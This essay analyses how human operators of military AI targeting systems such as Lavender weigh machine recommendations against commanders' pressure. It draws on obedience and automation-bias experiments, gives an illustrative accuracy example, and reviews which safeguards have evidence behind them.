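The testimony about Lavender leaves it unclear whether the Israeli officers were permitted or ordered to follow its lists. They said they had approval to adopt the lists, which sounds like permission, but also that the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's outputs as orders. If they understood this as a command, it came from the army, and Lavender had only the authority the army delegated to it. An American operator in the same position could be charged with disobeying an order only if a prosecutor could identify the person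 who gave it.

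## What the experiments imply for operators

The experiments give little reason to fear that operators will approve a bad target because a machine insists on it. Operators are more likely to approve one because they trust the machine's recommendation while a commander presses them to hurry. None of the experiments described so far tested that combination.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post that Admiral Brad Cooper wrote during the war with Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." A person who makes the final decision can still approve the wrong target, so the pressures on that person at the time matter.

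### The laboratory and the targeting cell

The table compares an operator with participants in two kinds of experiment. In one kind, a robot told people to continue with a task. In the other, a machine advised them about a military target.

| | Robot giving instructions | Machine giving advice | Operator reviewing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs | A robot, with researchers behind it | Nobody; the machine only recommends | A commander; the software recommends |
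| What is asked | Keep renaming files, practicing or giving shocks | Identify a target, then answer again after the advice | Check a proposed target, then approve or reject it |
| Who is harmed, and how visibly | The participant, through boredom, or a learner crying out behind a wall | Nobody; the victims are imaginary | Real people, who may appear only as a name, a record or an image |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 minutes | Often seconds | Weeks for some planned strikes, about 20 seconds in testimony about Lavender |
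| Feedback | The learner's cries, or a made-up score | Usually none | A damage report, which may not reveal a mistaken identity |
| Training | None needed | Some participants were cadets | Training in the job and in the law of war |
| Cost of refusing | An awkward moment; participants usually kept their pay | None | None in law for rejecting a recommendation, but possible punishment for disobeying a commander |

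Some of these differences suggest that operators would obey more often than participants did, since an officer who defies a superior may lose a career, while participants could walk out without losing anything. Others suggest that operators would obey less often, because they have training, can consult colleagues, and know that the people on the list are real. Nobody knows the combined effect of these differences, so laboratory obedience rates cannot predict how many bad targets operators will approve.

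In most versions of Milgram's experiment, teachers heard the learner protest as the shocks grew stronger. Operators may get less feedback, learning that a missile hit the right house but not whether the man inside was a militant. Operators who never hear about their mistakes can't learn how far to trust the software. Participants in the simulated drone strikes weren't told about their mistakes either, and they trusted a robot whose advice was random.

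### The commander behind the machine

The robots that repeatedly urged people to keep renaming files or practicing were weaker authorities than humans, but this doesn't show that operators will resist AI. People were in charge of every one of these robots, and some participants obeyed with those people in mind, such as the man who begged the robot not to tell the lead researcher that he had quit. Even the robot that guarded a building's exit, with no researcher in sight, was presumably put there by somebody in charge.

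The robot experiments suggest that a machine has little authority of its own. But operators of a targeting system answer to a commander, who can order them to use it, set their quotas and write their evaluations. The experiments don't show how much authority the system gains from a commander's backing, because no researcher has a commander's power over participants.

The commander may never mention an individual target. An order to review 50 targets in four hours sounds like ordinary management, but it leaves less than five minutes for each. An operator who follows it obeys the commander on pace while relying on the machine's judgment of the targets. Such an operator could approve a school as a target without ever wanting to refuse, very unlike a participant sweating at Milgram's shock generator.

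War on the Rocks (2026) argues that this is a problem of institutions, not software, and that whether officers treat careful judgment as a duty or a delay depends on doctrine, the commander's attitude and the standards for evaluating staff. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if standing procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault, not a biased operator. They also doubt the early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds for each target, and think the army's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. Whichever account is right, commanders set the conditions under which people reviewed the names.

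Researchers could test the combined effect of an officer's quota and an AI's recommendation. Cadets would review proposed targets, some of them wrong, with enough information on file to catch the errors. An officer would order half the cadets to finish a set number each hour and let the others work at their own pace. Within each half, only some cadets would see an AI's recommendation.

The researchers could distinguish between obedience, reliance on advice and automation bias if the cadets also wrote down a private opinion before each decision and the software logged which files they opened.

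### Harm at a distance

Operators are also a long way from the people they may harm, and distance made Milgram's participants more obedient. In Haslam and colleagues' figures, 26 of 40 people gave the maximum shock when the learner sat in another room and never spoke. That fell to 16 when he sat in the same room, and to 12 when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Obedience was highest when somebody else pressed the switch. An operator is usually removed from the harm in both ways, since the target may be hundreds of miles away and another crew fires the weapon.

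In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) used brain scans to look for a reason. Participants told someone else to give a volunteer mild but real shocks in return for a little money. Sometimes they chose freely, as a commander would, and sometimes they passed on the experimenter's order. Brain regions linked to empathy responded about equally in both roles, and more weakly than they had in people who pressed the button themselves.

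The people who pressed the button came from an earlier experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The scans also cover only 23 of the 40 participants. The researchers left out 12 people for ordering too few shocks to analyze, so the result is weak evidence about those who were most reluctant to hurt anyone.

In a second experiment, Caspar and colleagues had either a human or a robot carry out the order. People felt no less control over the outcome when the robot did it, and no more, but one brain response to the victim's pain was stronger. Giving orders through a chain seems to dull people's reactions, but replacing the last human in the chain with a machine did not dull them further.

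An operator's distance from the harm also depends on what the screen shows. An operator watching live video of a family entering a building is closer, in the sense that mattered in Milgram's experiments, than one who sees a name and a score.

### Reasons to expect better of operators

The strongest evidence against these fears comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) that people were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap.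 The researchers found no automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't trust a machine merely because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they check its work, because they could trust an AI less than an intelligence officer and still trust both too much. They could also approve fewer of the AI's targets without identifying which ones are wrong. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky mentions a superior pressing for approvals.

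That may be why the result is hard to reconcile with the testimony about Lavender, a conflict that a reader of Schneier on Security also noticed. Another reader, summarizing the full paper, reports that people who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. If so, the same officers might be much less cautious in the weeks after an attack on their own country.

Experience also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, all four of which tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Where studies of that kind did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker than among paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and good reason to rush. Trained officers should therefore do better than the public, although an officer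 with a quota also has a reason to rush.

Operators do not work alone, either. Lawyers review planned strikes, and an officer who approves an unlawful attack can face prosecution. These safeguards encourage care, but they help less when everyone relies on the same information. A lawyer who reads the same outdated record as the analyst will probably repeat the analyst's mistake, so the second approval may add no protection against it.

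Ignoring a machine that is right can also be dangerous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### What officer training changes

Officers learn that they are accountable for their actions, which might protect them from seeing themselves as someone else's instrument. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested this in Belgium in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. Participants could give another person a painful shock for money. In some rounds they chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them what to do. After each key press, they estimated the delay before a tone. Shorter estimates suggest a stronger feeling of control.

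The 39 civilian students judged the delay shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The 38 first-year cadets showed no such difference, apparently because they felt little control even when they chose freely. In a second experiment, new cadets and privates again showed no difference. Senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years, responded like the civilians.

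Officer training may therefore restore a feeling of control that military life had weakened, but the effect appeared only when the officers were free to choose. Under orders, their feeling of control dropped, as it did in civilians. A second measure, the brain's response to the tone, stayed strong in the senior cadets even under orders. Such training would probably help an operator who is truly free to reject a target more than one whose commander wants approvals.

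Caspar and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they compared different people at different career stages rather than following the same cadets over time. Hardly anyone disobeyed, so the experiment can't show whether feeling in control helps a person refuse. In a later brain-imaging study, which Neuroscience News describes in *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, orders reduced the feeling of control in 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians alike.

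The most direct comparison of refusals is less encouraging. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that 53 military participants disobeyed an experimenter's orders less often than 56 civilians did. Giving a volunteer a mild shock is not a crime, so the result does not mean that soldiers would carry out an atrocity. But it does not support the idea that military training in itself makes people more willing to refuse. In *What it is like to work with the military for an experiment?*, Caspar writes that she dreams of developing training that helps soldiers switch between obeying when they should and deciding for themselves.

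### Why overall accuracy can hide the harm

Deferring to an accurate machine can improve an operator's decisions overall and still cause more people to be killed by mistake. The following example is illustrative and uses round numbers close to some of the reported ones.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, and 100 of the targets are wrong. An operator who judges each case alone is right about 70 percent of the valid targets and 70 percent of the wrong ones. This operator approves 630 of the 900 valid targets and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, and rejects the other 340, of which 270 are valid and 70 are wrong.

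If the operator gives way in two-thirds of these disagreements, about as often as people did in the drone experiments, the approved list gains 180 valid targets and about 47 wrong ones.

| Operator | Valid targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 630 | 30 | 700 |
| Gives way in two-thirds of disagreements | 810 | about 77 | about 833 |
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 900 |

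Correct decisions rise from 700 to about 833, while wrong approvals rise from 30 to about 77. An operator who approves everything without checking scores highest on overall accuracy.

This happens because valid targets outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so giving way is usually right. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, whether the operator spared a militant or approved an attack on a civilian's home. In this example, operators who give way approve 180 more valid targets and 47 more wrong ones, which does more harm than good if attacking a wrong target is more than about four times as bad as missing a valid one. Analysts can often look again at a target they missed, though a militant who escapes may also kill people.

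Even the 180 extra valid targets are not all a clear gain. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back simply because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. At those rates, humans would take ten years to list 1,000 targets and the AI would take 20 days, so the 77 wrong approvals would also come within 20 days.

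Real operators could do better or worse than the one in this example. People in the drone experiments deferred more often when they were unsure, so an operator who is confident about the clearest errors might not defer on those. But the example assumes that the operator can spot 70 of the 100 errors. If the operator and the software depend on the same faulty database, the operator may spot very few.

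### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Most of the evidence for safeguards comes from laboratories and from tasks that look little like targeting. The evidence is strongest for letting a colleague dissent. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants in Milgram's experiment went to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the ordinary version. When the two colleagues instead urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 went to the end, an increase that could be due to chance. However, watching someone else refuse made no difference in Burger's replication, which is a reason for caution.

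Dissent may also help against bad advice. In the experiment by Tossell and colleagues, nearly all the cadets who changed their choice after a first recommendation changed it again after the opposite one, and just over half returned to their original choice. They may have followed whatever they read last, so an operator should probably see the case for and against a target at the same time. The dissenting colleague also needs separate information, such as a recent satellite image, or the two are likely to make the same mistake.

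Fairly good indirect evidence supports giving operators a way to refuse without confronting a superior. Far fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. A targeting cell could let operators press a button to send a doubtful target to an independent reviewer. But the system should record these referrals. When the experimenter was absent, some of Milgram's participants secretly gave the lowest shock, and a commander who never hears about quiet refusals won't learn that the target list is bad.

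A legal right to refuse orders is of limited help. In a 2025 poll of 818 American troops, only 9 percent said they would "obey any order," according to Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*. But DLN News (2025) notes that fewer troops were ready to disobey specific orders, such as one to torture, than accepted the general duty to disobey unlawful orders. An order to work faster is even harder to refuse because it looks lawful. *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes the conflict this creates for American officers, whose professional code requires them to obey lawful orders but also to disobey unethical ones.

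Having operators judge a target before they see the machine's output is sensible but clearly not enough. Participants in the drone experiments did this and still changed most of the answers that the robot disputed. No group saw the robot's opinion first, so the experiments can't show how much worse that would have been. An early judgment does leave a record that would let investigators find cases where an operator had doubts and dropped them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs make people verify an output for themselves.

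Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. They made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, which helps only when the recommendations are right. Software that recommends less might be safer. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people made fewer correct decisions with an imperfect system that recommended actions than with one that only supplied information.

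Test cases with known errors also have some indirect support. Kahn and colleagues cite another review, which found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore grow less watchful as the software improves, and planted errors could keep them alert. Planted errors would also show how often an operator approves false targets, which can't be seen from overall accuracy. The operator in the example who gives way would approve about 15 of 20. The system would have to remove each planted target before a crew could act on it. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommends a related measure, an officer in each unit who records the software's flaws and its users' mistakes.

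Naming a responsible person could help or do harm, depending on who it is. When Milgram's experimenter accepted responsibility, Fred Prozi went on giving shocks, and an operator may also worry less if told that the commander will answer for everything. Le and Caspar found that people who felt more responsible disobeyed somewhat more often, which favors naming the operator, but the link was weak. An operator with 20 seconds per target also has little real control, and *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people in this position can become "moral scapegoats" for a machine's mistakes. Commanders may not feel responsible either. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), people felt less in control both when they gave orders and when they received them. It would be fairer to name the operator as responsible for the check and the commander as responsible for the time allowed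 for it.

A minimum review time has the least evidence to support it, although it addresses the complaint about Lavender most directly. Participants in the West Point experiment had either seven or ten seconds, too small a difference to show much. Extra time would not have helped participants in the drone experiments, who had nothing left to check. It could help an operator who has new images to compare, but an operator could also leave a file open for ten minutes and learn nothing. A commander who sets a ten-minute minimum also has to lower the quota or add staff, because operators could not otherwise meet both requirements.
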